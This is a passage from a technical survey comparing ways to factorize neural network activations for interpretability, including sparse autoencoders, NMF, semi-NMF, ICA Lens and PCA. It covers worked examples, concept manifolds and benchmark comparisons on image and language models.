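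"Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning" (Yun et al., 2021) learned one overcomplete dictionary for all the layers of BERT and computed each code with FISTA. It used a shared dictionary because each layer adds its output to its input, so patterns from early layers were expected to persist. To show where an atom emerged, the paper plotted the average of the atom's 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. The curves were fairly smooth, and they tended to peak early for atoms that stood for one meaning of a word and later for atoms that stood for patterns across a phrase or sentence.

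One atom responded to the word "left". At layer 0, its coefficient was about the same for every meaning of the word, but by layer 4 it was high when "left" was a verb and lower when it was not. A classifier that used only this coefficient identified the verbs with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, and an older tagging program scored 94.1%. The comparison favours the atom because its classifier had to learn about only one word. Still, it shows that a single coefficient can distinguish the verb from other uses, even though the dictionary was learned without labels for the word's meanings.

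One less expected atom responded to runs of adjectives, as in film reviews, and became reliable by layer 8. Another responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", though at earlier layers brackets and numbers were enough to activate it. Yun and colleagues had combined an overcomplete dictionary, sparse non-negative codes and a language model more than two years before the SAE papers of 2023. The main thing their method lacked was a learned encoder.

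CRAFT appeared in November 2022. In the 2023 conference version, Fel and colleagues say that one could interpret each input as a "superposition of concepts", and cite a 2022 paper on superposition in toy models. They mean that an activation is a sum of several concepts, not that a layer has more concepts than dimensions, since their method assumes that the number of concepts k is much smaller than the number of dimensions p.

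*A Holistic Approach* followed in June 2023. It presented concept extraction as dictionary learning and argued that NMF suits superposition because its atoms need not be perpendicular, so one neuron can contribute to several concepts. But the first version listed constraints only for k-means, PCA and NMF. A revised version includes one for SAEs and cites the October 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues. Researchers studying image classifiers therefore added SAEs in response to the work on language models.

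The SAE in the revised paper also differs from those for language models. Its encoder has three layers, with 128, 64 and 10 units, so the dictionary has only 10 atoms. It uses ReLUs to make the codes non-negative and somewhat sparse, and training starts from a dictionary based on the singular vectors of A. This SAE is closer to semi-NMF with a learned encoder than to an overcomplete sparse code.

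*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared in September 2023. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported results for a one-layer transformer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The September paper describes its method as building on work by Sharkey and colleagues and as similar to that of Yun and colleagues, and it credits Olshausen and Field with the underlying problem. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to the same sparse coding tradition, which also includes work by Lewicki and Sejnowski in 2000 and lecture notes by Ng from 2011.

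The acknowledged influence thus runs from neuroscience through sparse coding to language models, with Yun and colleagues as a close predecessor. The image researchers independently developed a very similar mathematical description a few months before the autumn papers, but without the overcomplete dictionary, the L1 penalty or, at first, the encoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) credits *A Holistic Approach*, among other papers, with establishing that current methods for extracting concepts are forms of sparse coding. This shows that the framework influenced later work, although Fel is an author of both papers.

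### One dictionary per class or one for everything

CRAFT and ICE build a separate dictionary for each class, while a language-model SAE uses a single dictionary for all text. Fel and colleagues point out that the class dictionaries together are overcomplete. With 25 atoms for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet50 layer of 2,048 channels would have 25,000 atoms.

This comparison is partly right. Photographs of parachutes contain only a few of the concepts a network represents, so a small dictionary is enough for that one class. Each image also uses atoms from only one class, so its code over the combined dictionary is sparse. But the network's prediction selects those atoms before the factorization begins, whereas an SAE selects them based on the activation itself.

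Grass appears in the photographs of many classes, so the combined dictionary may contain hundreds of slightly different grass atoms, and the method does not identify them as the same concept. A general dictionary could use one atom for all of them and show which classes share it. It might also contain an atom for spacesuits, which would show whether the network had recognized the suit of the astronaut it mislabelled "shovel".

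General dictionaries need far more data and atoms than class-specific ones, and a concept that matters only within one class may be too rare for the algorithm to assign it an atom. For someone who wants to understand one class, 25 atoms are also much easier to inspect than several thousand.

### What an encoder can miss

Although these methods share an objective, they compute codes differently, so the same activation and dictionary can produce different codes. CRAFT finds the best non-negative code for each new image, and Yun and colleagues approximate the best sparse code with FISTA. An SAE computes its code in one pass through the encoder. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap, because the encoder learns one mapping for all inputs instead of solving the problem anew for each one.

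The three atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) show that more training cannot always close this gap. Suppose the encoder should activate d₃ for positive multiples of d₃, but not for positive multiples of d₁ or d₂ alone. It computes d₃'s coefficient as ReLU(a · w + b), with weights w and bias b. This coefficient is zero for every positive multiple of d₁ and d₂ only if d₁ · w, d₂ · w and b are all zero or negative. But d₃ equals 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so d₃ · w is then also zero or negative, and the encoder doesn't activate d₃ for any positive multiple of d₃.

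Sparse coding handles this case. With λ = 0.5, it gives (0, 0, 4.5) for the activation (3, 4) and (2.5, 0, 0) for (3, 0), because it chooses all the coefficients together rather than testing for each atom separately. A TopK encoder with s = 1 also succeeds, since it keeps only the atom with the largest pre-activation. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the atoms may overlap less and the gap may be smaller, but a ReLU encoder will still have difficulty detecting an atom that is close to a sum of others.

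The encoder also affects which dictionary an SAE learns. During training, an atom is useful only if the encoder can detect when to activate it, so the SAE may learn atoms that are easy to detect rather than those that would give the best sparse codes. Those codes are not necessarily correct either, since they depend on λ and on the assumption that concepts are sparse. An analyst can still check how much the encoder misses by keeping the SAE's dictionary fixed and solving for the codes directly.

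The SAE's simple encoder makes it easier to locate a concept in the input. With a ReLU encoder, the derivative of an active coefficient is the corresponding column of W, so the SAE does not need the implicit differentiation that CRAFT uses.

### Concept cones

Donoho and Stodden described NMF using a cone, the set of all non-negative combinations of the atoms. Rocchi and colleagues extend this cone to other methods and call it the concept cone. They use it to compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict scores for labelled concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Both kinds of model have a list of concept directions, so each defines a cone.

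The comparison offers a partial test of an SAE, which normally has no correct answer to check against. Rocchi and colleagues ask whether a few SAE atoms, combined with non-negative weights, can reconstruct the direction of each labelled concept. They do not expect every atom to match a label, since the SAE may find concepts that nobody labelled. In their experiments, SAEs matched the labelled concepts best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

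The cone omits much of what distinguishes one dictionary from another. Adding the atom (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves their cone unchanged but reduces the explanation of (3, 4) from two concepts to one. The cone of the three directions at 120° fills the plane, so they can rebuild any direction in it, including a random one. Knowing that a direction lies in the cone is therefore informative only when combined with a limit on the number of atoms. Rocchi and colleagues measure sparsity and alignment as well as coverage, and argue that no single measure is enough.

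Rocchi and colleagues say that every method in their list has non-negative codes, but PCA's coefficients can have either sign. A PCA dictionary can therefore reconstruct any point in the subspace spanned by its atoms, not just points in a cone.

A more serious difficulty is that the directions in a concept bottleneck model are detectors, whereas the atoms in an SAE's decoder describe what a concept adds to the activation. A concept bottleneck model computes each concept's score from the dot product of the activation with a weight vector, as an SAE's encoder does. For the earlier atoms (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), one detector that measures the amount of the first concept exactly is proportional to (10, 4, −2). The negative entry cancels the contribution of the second concept and puts the detector outside the cone of the two atoms. A correct dictionary could therefore fail to contain a correct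 detector. Comparing detectors with the SAE's encoder weights, or comparing the two models' scores on the same images, would avoid this problem.

### Concepts that are curved sets

All five methods in the table rebuild an activation from fixed directions, but some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. The best-known example is the days of the week, which language models represent in a circle. Bhalla and colleagues varied one concept at a time in otherwise similar sentences and found other curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Colours, for example, lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as another dimension.

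They also tested whether the model uses these shapes. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly. In tasks such as naming a colour or describing a temperature, the outputs also changed in a predictable order. This is better evidence than a plot of the activations, since a shape could appear in the plot without affecting the output.

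Bhalla and colleagues call such a shape a concept manifold. They propose that an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold relevant to the input. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, so a concept can vary only in amount. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks always satisfy the more general model, and they say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly out of hope.

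A dictionary can represent a circle in different ways. PCA needs only two atoms, because the circle lies in a plane. With non-negative codes, two atoms can reconstruct only the points in the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. Alternatively, the dictionary can give each part of the circle its own atom, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. For example, seven atoms could stand for the seven days of the week. The reconstruction would be perfect and each atom would have a clear name, but no single atom would show that Sunday is next to Monday.

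Hue has no natural divisions, so the number of pieces an SAE splits it into depends on the size of the dictionary. If seven evenly spaced atoms cover a circle and each point uses only one, the squared error for a point halfway between two atoms is 19% of the point's squared length. With 28 atoms, it falls to about 1%. A larger SAE can therefore keep finding finer "concepts" that are only smaller pieces of the same continuous range.

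Bhalla and colleagues prove that a small group of atoms can capture a whole manifold under certain conditions. Suppose the manifold lies in an m-dimensional subspace, the dictionary contains m atoms that span this subspace, and all atoms in the dictionary have length 1. If the dot product of any two atoms is at most 1/(2m − 1) in absolute value (1/3 for a plane) and the reconstruction error is small, an ideal sparse coding algorithm will reconstruct every point on the manifold from those m atoms. The result does not guarantee that training will find such a dictionary, or that a trained encoder will use those atoms.

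Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made by summing points from known manifolds in 128 dimensions. With 512 atoms, the SAEs captured the manifolds' shapes best when about four atoms were active at a time. With fewer active, the SAEs split the shapes among atoms that other manifolds also used. With more, many redundant atoms responded to each point and each atom became less specific, which they call dilution. SAEs for real language models also tended to mix atoms that covered narrow ranges with others that overlapped them.

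An SAE can have a low reconstruction error despite this problem. Codes that reconstruct the activations well must preserve the manifold's shape, but they may spread it over many atoms that make little sense individually. Changing a single coefficient can also push an activation off the manifold instead of moving it along the manifold, which may explain why controlling a model through one atom often works poorly.

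One remedy is to look for groups of atoms after training. Bhalla and colleagues do this by using a statistical model from physics to find which atoms are active together and which exclude each other. Atoms that jointly span a manifold tend to be active together, while atoms that tile it exclude one another, as atoms for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would. In the artificial data, this method recovered the groups and their shapes without labels. It is less reliable for real models because many atoms respond to a mixture of things. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it the best option until there are methods that look for manifolds directly.

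## Factorizing the activations of language models

When researchers factorize a language model's activations, each row of the matrix usually represents a token or a short excerpt rather than an image patch. A token's activation vector also reflects its context, because a transformer passes information between positions. In models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, that context includes only the preceding text. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows this with a paragraph that contrasts a bank full of vaults with a bank of earth beside a river. At the second "bank", GPT-2's strongest components still included financial ones, because the model had not yet reached the words "of earth".

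Many of these activations are negative, so ordinary NMF cannot reconstruct them. Most current language models replace the ReLU with smoother functions that can return slightly negative values, and they often multiply the result by a second number that can be positive or negative. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing the activations to make them non-negative may distort the structure of the activation space. Researchers have instead changed the network, allowed negative entries in the dictionary, or used ICA, which does not restrict signs.

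### Adding a ReLU to a text classifier

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) extended CRAFT to text in *COCKATIEL*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The classifier ends in a small network with one hidden layer, and they added a ReLU after that layer so that NMF could factorize its activations. They present COCKATIEL as a method for already trained models, but a classifier without a suitable ReLU needs this change first. The explanation then describes the changed network.

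Each row of A is the activation vector of an excerpt from a text that the classifier assigned to one class. An excerpt can be a whole review, a sentence or a clause. Jourdan and colleagues rejected single words because a word alone is usually too vague to explain a decision. As in CRAFT, Sobol indices rank the concepts. To find the words behind a concept, Jourdan and colleagues remove one word at a time and record how much the concept's coefficient falls. This avoids tracing gradients through the transformer's attention layers, which move information between tokens.

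The main test used 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The classifier was trained only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL's best-matching concept for each aspect had an average F1 score of 47.0%, compared with 40.9% for ConRAT, a model that extracts concepts as it classifies. COCKATIEL's score was highest for appearance, at 69.4%, and only 32.4% for palate. It found more of the marked text than ConRAT (58.4% against 39.7%), but a slightly smaller share of the text it selected was marked (40.6% against 43.8%). The scores are somewhat inflated, because Jourdan and colleagues chose the concept for each aspect using the same reviews on which they scored it.

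On film reviews, they named the top positive concepts "the favorite movie", a technically good film, and a good comedy or family film. Deleting concepts in order of their Sobol indices changed the classifier's output faster than deleting them in random order, so the ranking contains some information, although random order is an easy baseline to beat.

### Semi-NMF of groups of neurons

A model that generates text has no small set of classes from which to build separate dictionaries. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factorize its MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in an MLP layer and vᵢ is the vector that this neuron adds per unit of activation,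 the layer's output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … .

Shafran and colleagues record the neurons' activations for every token in a set of sentences. With tokens as rows and neurons as columns, semi-NMF looks for A ≈ ZD with a non-negative code Z and a dictionary D that may have negative entries. It starts from random numbers and alternates two updates:

D ← (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀA

Z ← Z ∘ √( ([ADᵀ]⁺ + Z[DDᵀ]⁻) / ([ADᵀ]⁻ + Z[DDᵀ]⁺) )

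Here [X]⁺ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the rest to zero, while [X]⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries. The square root and the division apply entry by entry, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix inverse stable.

Apart from λ, the first update is ordinary least squares, which is possible because D has no sign constraint. The second adapts Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule. With negative atoms, the dot products in that rule could be negative and produce negative coefficients, so semi-NMF moves their negative parts to the other side of the fraction. A positive coefficient stops changing when the numerator and denominator are equal, which happens when ADᵀ = ZDDᵀ, as in ordinary NMF.

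Suppose the atoms are d₁ = (2, −1) and d₂ = (0, 1), and the activation is (2, 1), which equals d₁ + 2d₂. A starting code of (1, 1) rebuilds the activation as (2, 0), with an error of 1. The top of the fraction is (4, 2) and the bottom is (5, 1), so the new code is (0.89, 1.41) and the error falls to 0.28. A second update gives (0.89, 1.64) and an error of 0.11. Further updates approach the correct code (1, 2).

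Without another constraint, semi-NMF with two or more atoms never has a unique answer. Replacing d₁ with d₁ − d₂ and adding the first coefficient to the second always gives the same reconstruction. In the example, this gives 1 × (2, −2) + 3 × (0, 1), which is again (2, 1). Ordinary NMF often rules out such replacements because the new atom would have negative entries.

Shafran and colleagues add a constraint that blocks many of them here too. At each step, they keep only the 1% of entries in each atom with the largest absolute values (5% in GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons) and set the others to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose MLP layers have 14,336 neurons, each atom is a group of about 143 neurons. Subtracting one atom from another usually gives a larger group, and the constraint would set the extra entries to zero. This makes the dictionary sparse, whereas SAEs and sparse coding make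 the code sparse.

Each atom also translates directly into a vector in the residual stream. If dⱼᵢ is the weight of neuron i in atom j, that vector is

fⱼ = dⱼ₁v₁ + dⱼ₂v₂ + … .

The layer's output is linear in the neurons' activations, so it is approximately the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the token's coefficient for the corresponding atom. An SAE trained on the residual stream also gives vectors in the residual stream, but does not show which neurons produce them.

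### Detecting and steering concepts

For the detection test, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each atom after reading the passages with its highest coefficients. Shafran and colleagues then generated five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones. In each sentence, they found the token whose activation was most similar to the atom by cosine similarity, and they averaged these highest values over each group of sentences. The detection score is

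log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences).

A positive score means that the atom matches the fitting sentences better. The tests covered 100, 200, 300 and 400 atoms per layer on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. More than 75% of the atoms had positive scores. The scores were comparable to those of public SAEs trained on the outputs of the MLP layers, and higher than those of SAEs with 100 atoms trained on the same activations as semi-NMF.

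For Llama with 100 atoms, the average score ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. With natural logarithms, a typical middle-layer score of 0.81 means the similarity is about 2.2 times as high for the fitting sentences. However, a ratio can be large even if both similarities are tiny. The test also uses plain cosine similarity for every method, so it ignores the thresholds that an SAE's encoder learns to decide when an atom is active.

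To test whether atoms affect the output, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one atom while the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions and generated eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per atom. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the atom's label and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The atom's final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best setting, so it is low if either rating is low.

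On Llama and Gemma, semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept. But the scores were low. For Llama, the average combined score was 0.10 out of a possible 2 in the first layer and at most 0.45 in the others.

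The comparison with difference-in-means also gives semi-NMF an advantage. In later layers, GPT-4o-mini wrote each atom's label from the words that the atom makes more or less likely, so the label describes the atom's effect. Difference-in-means was then fitted to sentences written to match that label. The same procedure applied to the SAEs, so this advantage does not explain why semi-NMF beat them.

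The small dataset is a more serious limitation. Shafran and colleagues chose 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website of labelled SAE features, and GPT-4o-mini wrote ten sentences about each. These 200 sentences probably contain only a few thousand tokens. A dictionary of 100 atoms is enough for such narrow material, just as 25 are enough for one class in CRAFT, but this does not show that semi-NMF can describe everything a model represents. The lack of data also made the small SAEs worse. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and compared 2,520 saved versions, but weak sparsity penalties left too many atoms active and strong ones left many unused.

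GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training sentences and the labels and judged the steering, so its biases could affect every stage. In a check on 50 examples, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the model's. This supports using the model as a judge, but doesn't show that its labels are accurate. Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small-scale evaluations and say that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

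### Merging narrow concepts into broader ones

Semi-NMF can also factorize its own dictionary. Shafran and colleagues approximate D by Z₁D₁, where D₁ has fewer atoms, which gives

A ≈ ZZ₁D₁.

The atoms in D₁ are broader patterns from which the narrower atoms are built, and the product ZZ₁ gives the amount of each broad pattern in each token. Repeating the factorization with 400, 200, 100 and 50 atoms produces a hierarchy, and gradient descent then adjusts all the levels together to reduce the total error. The atoms at every level are combinations of the same neurons, unlike CRAFT's concepts and sub-concepts.

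Shafran and colleagues used sentences about units of time to find GPT-2 atoms for single days, which merged into groups such as "weekend" and then into "day of week". The atoms for all seven days had some neurons in common, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the next-word scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 points and lowered the scores of all the other days except a few adjacent ones. Thursday's neurons also slightly raised the score of "Wednesday", and Saturday's raised the score of "Sunday".

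A broader test used 873 sentences about 50 everyday nouns and things related to them, such as cars and tyres. In Llama, 46% of the words that the narrower atoms promoted most were also among the top 50 words promoted by the broader atom above them, compared with 5% for an unrelated atom. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the model, not an artefact of the factorization.

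This control is too weak for that conclusion. The method builds narrow atoms from broad ones, so each broad atom should resemble the narrow atoms built from it and promote some of the same words, even if the grouping is arbitrary. The average of five unrelated atoms would probably also promote some words from each. Comparing the broad atoms with such averages would show whether the groups reflect more than this arithmetic. The weekday experiment is better evidence, because changing separate groups of neurons had different effects.

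### The 2023 comparison of SAEs with PCA and ICA

Shafran and colleagues left PCA and ICA out of their steering test because earlier work had found them worse than SAEs at changing a model's output. One paper they cite, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did compare SAEs with PCA on their effects on the output, but it compared SAEs with ICA only on how well a language model could describe their atoms.

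That comparison used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each atom after reading five passages that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the atom's activation on each token of ten other passages, five strongly activating and five random. The atom's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

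The researchers scored 150 atoms per method and compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, single coordinates of the residual stream and random directions. SAE atoms scored highest in the early layers, and ICA was the best of the alternatives. The SAEs' advantage shrank in later layers. They were comparable to ICA in layer 4, the second-to-last layer, and showed only a minimal improvement in the last.

An SAE atom is active on few tokens, whereas every PCA or ICA component has a nonzero value on nearly every token. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers counted only the strongest PCA and ICA components on each token as active, keeping as many as an SAE has active on average. This closed only a small part of the gap. They also found that atoms with more heavy-tailed activations were slightly easier to describe, and suggested this was why ICA, which looks for non-Gaussian directions, did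 better than the other baselines.

### How ICA Lens works

Liu and Han argue that ICA did poorly in 2023 partly because the researchers used a standard implementation that is unreliable on language models. A few tokens have extremely large activations, which can dominate the whitening step. A few components may also keep changing between iterations, so the algorithm never meets its stopping rule even though the others have settled.

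ICA Lens takes one million residual-stream activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. It rescales every activation vector to length 1, then centres and whitens the data and runs FastICA on a graphics card. It accepts the result if at least 95% of the components have stopped changing. Otherwise, it halves the number of components and tries again.

The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers were accepted before any halving.

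| Activations | All components must settle | 95% may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 2 | 6 |
| Rescaled to length 1 | 8 | 10 |

Rescaling accounts for most of the improvement from 2 layers to 10, and a looser standard accounts for the rest. Acceptance means only that the algorithm has converged, not that it would find the same directions in other text. With only 1,000 activations, very few for a 768-dimensional space, 9 layers passed, compared with 8 under the strict rule with a million activations.

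In many layers, ICA Lens keeps as many components as the space has dimensions. It can rebuild the rescaled activations exactly in those layers, so the lack of reconstruction error is not evidence for the components.

Liu and Han measure non-Gaussianity with excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardized coefficient, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a coefficient that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. For example, a coefficient that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. ICA components scored much higher than random directions, as expected, since ICA seeks non-Gaussian components. SAE atoms also scored higher than random directions, which is more informative because SAE training does not optimize for non-Gaussianity.

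They also shortened the text before a token to find how much of it a component needs to stay among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis usually needed less text, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Such components are easy to label because they often respond to a single word. Selecting components by kurtosis, or by how easily a model can describe them from short passages, therefore favours simple patterns over those that depend on a longer context.

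### Testing ICA Lens against SAEs

Experts examined 50 randomly chosen components from each of the three models. They could label 142 of the 150, including 127 with high confidence. Over a third of the components corresponded mainly to particular words, such as "after", while others responded to broader patterns such as video-game discussion. A second expert wrote new sentences to test the 127 confident labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This expert knew the original labels, so the test was not blind. The results show that many ICA components are recognizable, but not that they are more recognizable than SAE atoms, which the experts did not label in the same way.

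The direct comparisons use SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. In the sparse probing test, the researchers average each atom's activations over a text, pick the few atoms that best distinguish one class of texts from the others, and train a linear classifier on those atoms alone. Because ICA coefficients can have either sign, the researchers treat the positive and negative sides of each component as separate atoms. Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with large public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat smaller SAEs, so having fewer atoms does not fully explain its results there.

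The other test removes the atoms most closely associated with a class and measures how much this lowers the score of a classifier for that class, compared with classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the SAEs when the researchers removed a small or moderate number of atoms. With more removed, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better.

However, removing the same number of atoms is a different intervention in each method. An ICA component is nonzero on nearly every token, so removing one may change the activations more than removing an SAE atom. A zero coefficient in ICA also represents the average, as in centred PCA, rather than absence. Liu and Han cite a warning that this test is sensitive to its settings and should not be interpreted on its own.

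Most ICA components are only moderately similar to any SAE atom, so ICA does not simply recover a subset of the atoms. Liu and Han compared each component with the SAE atom closest to it in direction. In the random sample for GPT-2, the median component had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its closest atom, whereas the best match among 30,000 random directions would be only about 0.16. The similarities ranged from 0.10 to 0.75.

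These matches also helped them find errors in the labels of public SAEs. Neuronpedia labelled one Gemma atom "positive affirmations and encouragement", but the matching ICA component responded to writing about women. The SAE atom's activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman's interests and 77.0 for the same sentence about a man. It was 40.8 for a stereotypically male sentence that was just as positive.

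### Costs, limits and the disagreement with the 2023 study

ICA needs much less data than a large SAE. Liu and Han report that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, which is 4,000 to 16,000 times as many activations as ICA Lens uses for a layer. The whole collection contains hundreds of SAEs and took more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. However, ICA Lens finds at most one component per dimension, or 768 for GPT-2 Small, so it cannot give separate atoms to all the concepts of a layer in superposition. Liu and Han recommend it as a first look that takes little compute and can show where training an SAE is worthwhile, rather than as a replacement for SAEs.

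The 2023 study found SAE atoms easier to describe than ICA components, while Liu and Han found the two competitive. The 2023 researchers fitted ICA to about 4 million residual-stream activations, more than ICA Lens uses, so the amount of data cannot explain this difference. They limited the data because ICA converged slowly, which fits Liu and Han's criticism of the implementation. But the criticism alone does not show that a better implementation would have raised ICA's scores.

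The choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2023 study, SAEs had a clear advantage in Pythia's early layers, but it had nearly disappeared by the end of the network. Liu and Han ran their SAEBench tests on layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 and layers 12 and 20 of the two larger models, so they did not test the early layers where SAEs had done best. The two studies largely agree on later layers.

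The two studies also measured different things. The 2023 study did not use sparse probing, and Liu and Han did not compare ICA with SAEs on automated descriptions. A component can help classify texts even if a short description does not predict its activation on individual tokens, especially if that activation changes gradually over a whole passage. Running the ICA Lens procedure on Pythia-70M and scoring its components with the 2023 method would show how much of the original gap came from the implementation. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or could be improved substantially.

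## Reconstruction, sparsity and stability compared

One factorization method can look better than another simply because it had more atoms, used more of them on each input, or was trained on more data. Few published comparisons hold all three constant. Researchers also define error and stability differently, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

### How the scores work

The relative error is the size of the residual divided by the size of the data:

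relative error = ‖A − ZD‖ / ‖A‖.

It is 0 when ZD matches A exactly and 1 when ZD is zero everywhere. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) uses squares and takes the mean activation as its starting point:

FVU = ‖A − ZD‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²,

where every row of Ā is the mean activation. One minus the FVU is the variance explained, often written R².

These scores can differ widely. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a method reconstructs both as (10, 0). The relative error is only about 0.10, but the FVU is 1 because the reconstruction captures none of the difference between the two activations.

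Sparsity is either the share of zeros in the code or the number of non-zero coefficients per row, which researchers also call active coefficients.

To measure stability, researchers extract a dictionary twice, with different random seeds or different samples of data. They compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one dictionary and every atom of the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the atoms one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The stability score is the average similarity of the pairs.

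For example, suppose atom 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two atoms of the other dictionary, and atom 2 has similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing the atoms in their original order gives an average of 0.5, while the opposite pairing gives 0.75, which is the score. Some papers use a looser rule that lets several atoms share the same partner. In this example, that rule matches both atoms to the first atom of the other dictionary, for a score of 0.8. High stability does not show that the atoms are right, since a method that always returned the same wrong dictionary would score 1.

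*A Holistic Approach* (Fel et al.) adds two checks of whether rebuilt activations resemble real ones. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how far each rebuilt activation is from the nearest real one. The other score, which the paper calls FID, is the smallest average distance the rebuilt activations would have to move to have the same distribution as the real ones. If a channel takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often and a method rebuilds them all as 2, every rebuilt value matches a real one, so the distance that the OOD score measures is zero. The FID is 2/3, because two thirds of the values would have to move by 1.

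### PCA, k-means and NMF on three image classifiers

Fel and colleagues applied the three methods to the penultimate layers of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. Lower values in the table are better, except for the share of zeros.

| Network | Method | Relative error | Share of zeros | Instability | FID | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
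| EfficientNetV2 | PCA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 2.44 |
| EfficientNetV2 | K-means | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.76 |
| EfficientNetV2 | NMF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| ResNet50 | PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50 | NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| MobileNetV2 | PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
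| MobileNetV2 | K-means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

PCA has the lowest error on every network, as theory requires, and NMF is close behind. On ResNet50, requiring non-negative values raises the error only from 0.54 to 0.57, while allowing only one atom per image raises it to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking when they measured fidelity.

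The paper describes its sparsity score as the share of non-zero coefficients, but the values fit the share of zeros. PCA uses nearly every atom on every image, so its share of non-zeros would be close to 1, not 0. K-means uses one atom out of k, so its share of zeros is 1 − 1/k, or 0.95 when k is 20. The paper compares the three methods on the same data and probably at the same rank, which it does not state. If the rank was 20, NMF used about 11 atoms per image on ResNet50, while PCA used nearly all 20 and k-means used one.

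The instability scores come from repeating each extraction on different subsets of 1,000 images. They appear to be 1 minus the average cosine similarity, which would make PCA's similarity 0.62 on ResNet50, compared with 0.92 for k-means and 0.86 for NMF. PCA is deterministic, so its instability comes entirely from the change of images. If two principal directions have nearly equal variance, a slightly different sample can rotate both of them a long way within their plane while the plane hardly moves. The sign of a PCA atom is also arbitrary, and the paper does not say whether its matching allowed for this. If not, some of the instability could come from reversed signs.

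K-means has the best or tied-best OOD scores because each rebuilt activation is an average of real ones. But k-means also reduces thousands of images to a few points, which explains its poor FID on MobileNetV2. PCA can produce negative activations, which a ReLU never does. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance. NMF never has the worst score outright in their table, but someone who cares mainly about stability would choose k-means.

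Across four successive blocks of ResNet50, the methods' scores also tended to be better on the last one. This is weaker evidence for using late layers than it seems, because neural collapse makes a class's late activations easier to rebuild from a few atoms but also merges concepts, which none of these scores would detect.

### Lower error but less stable atoms in SAEs

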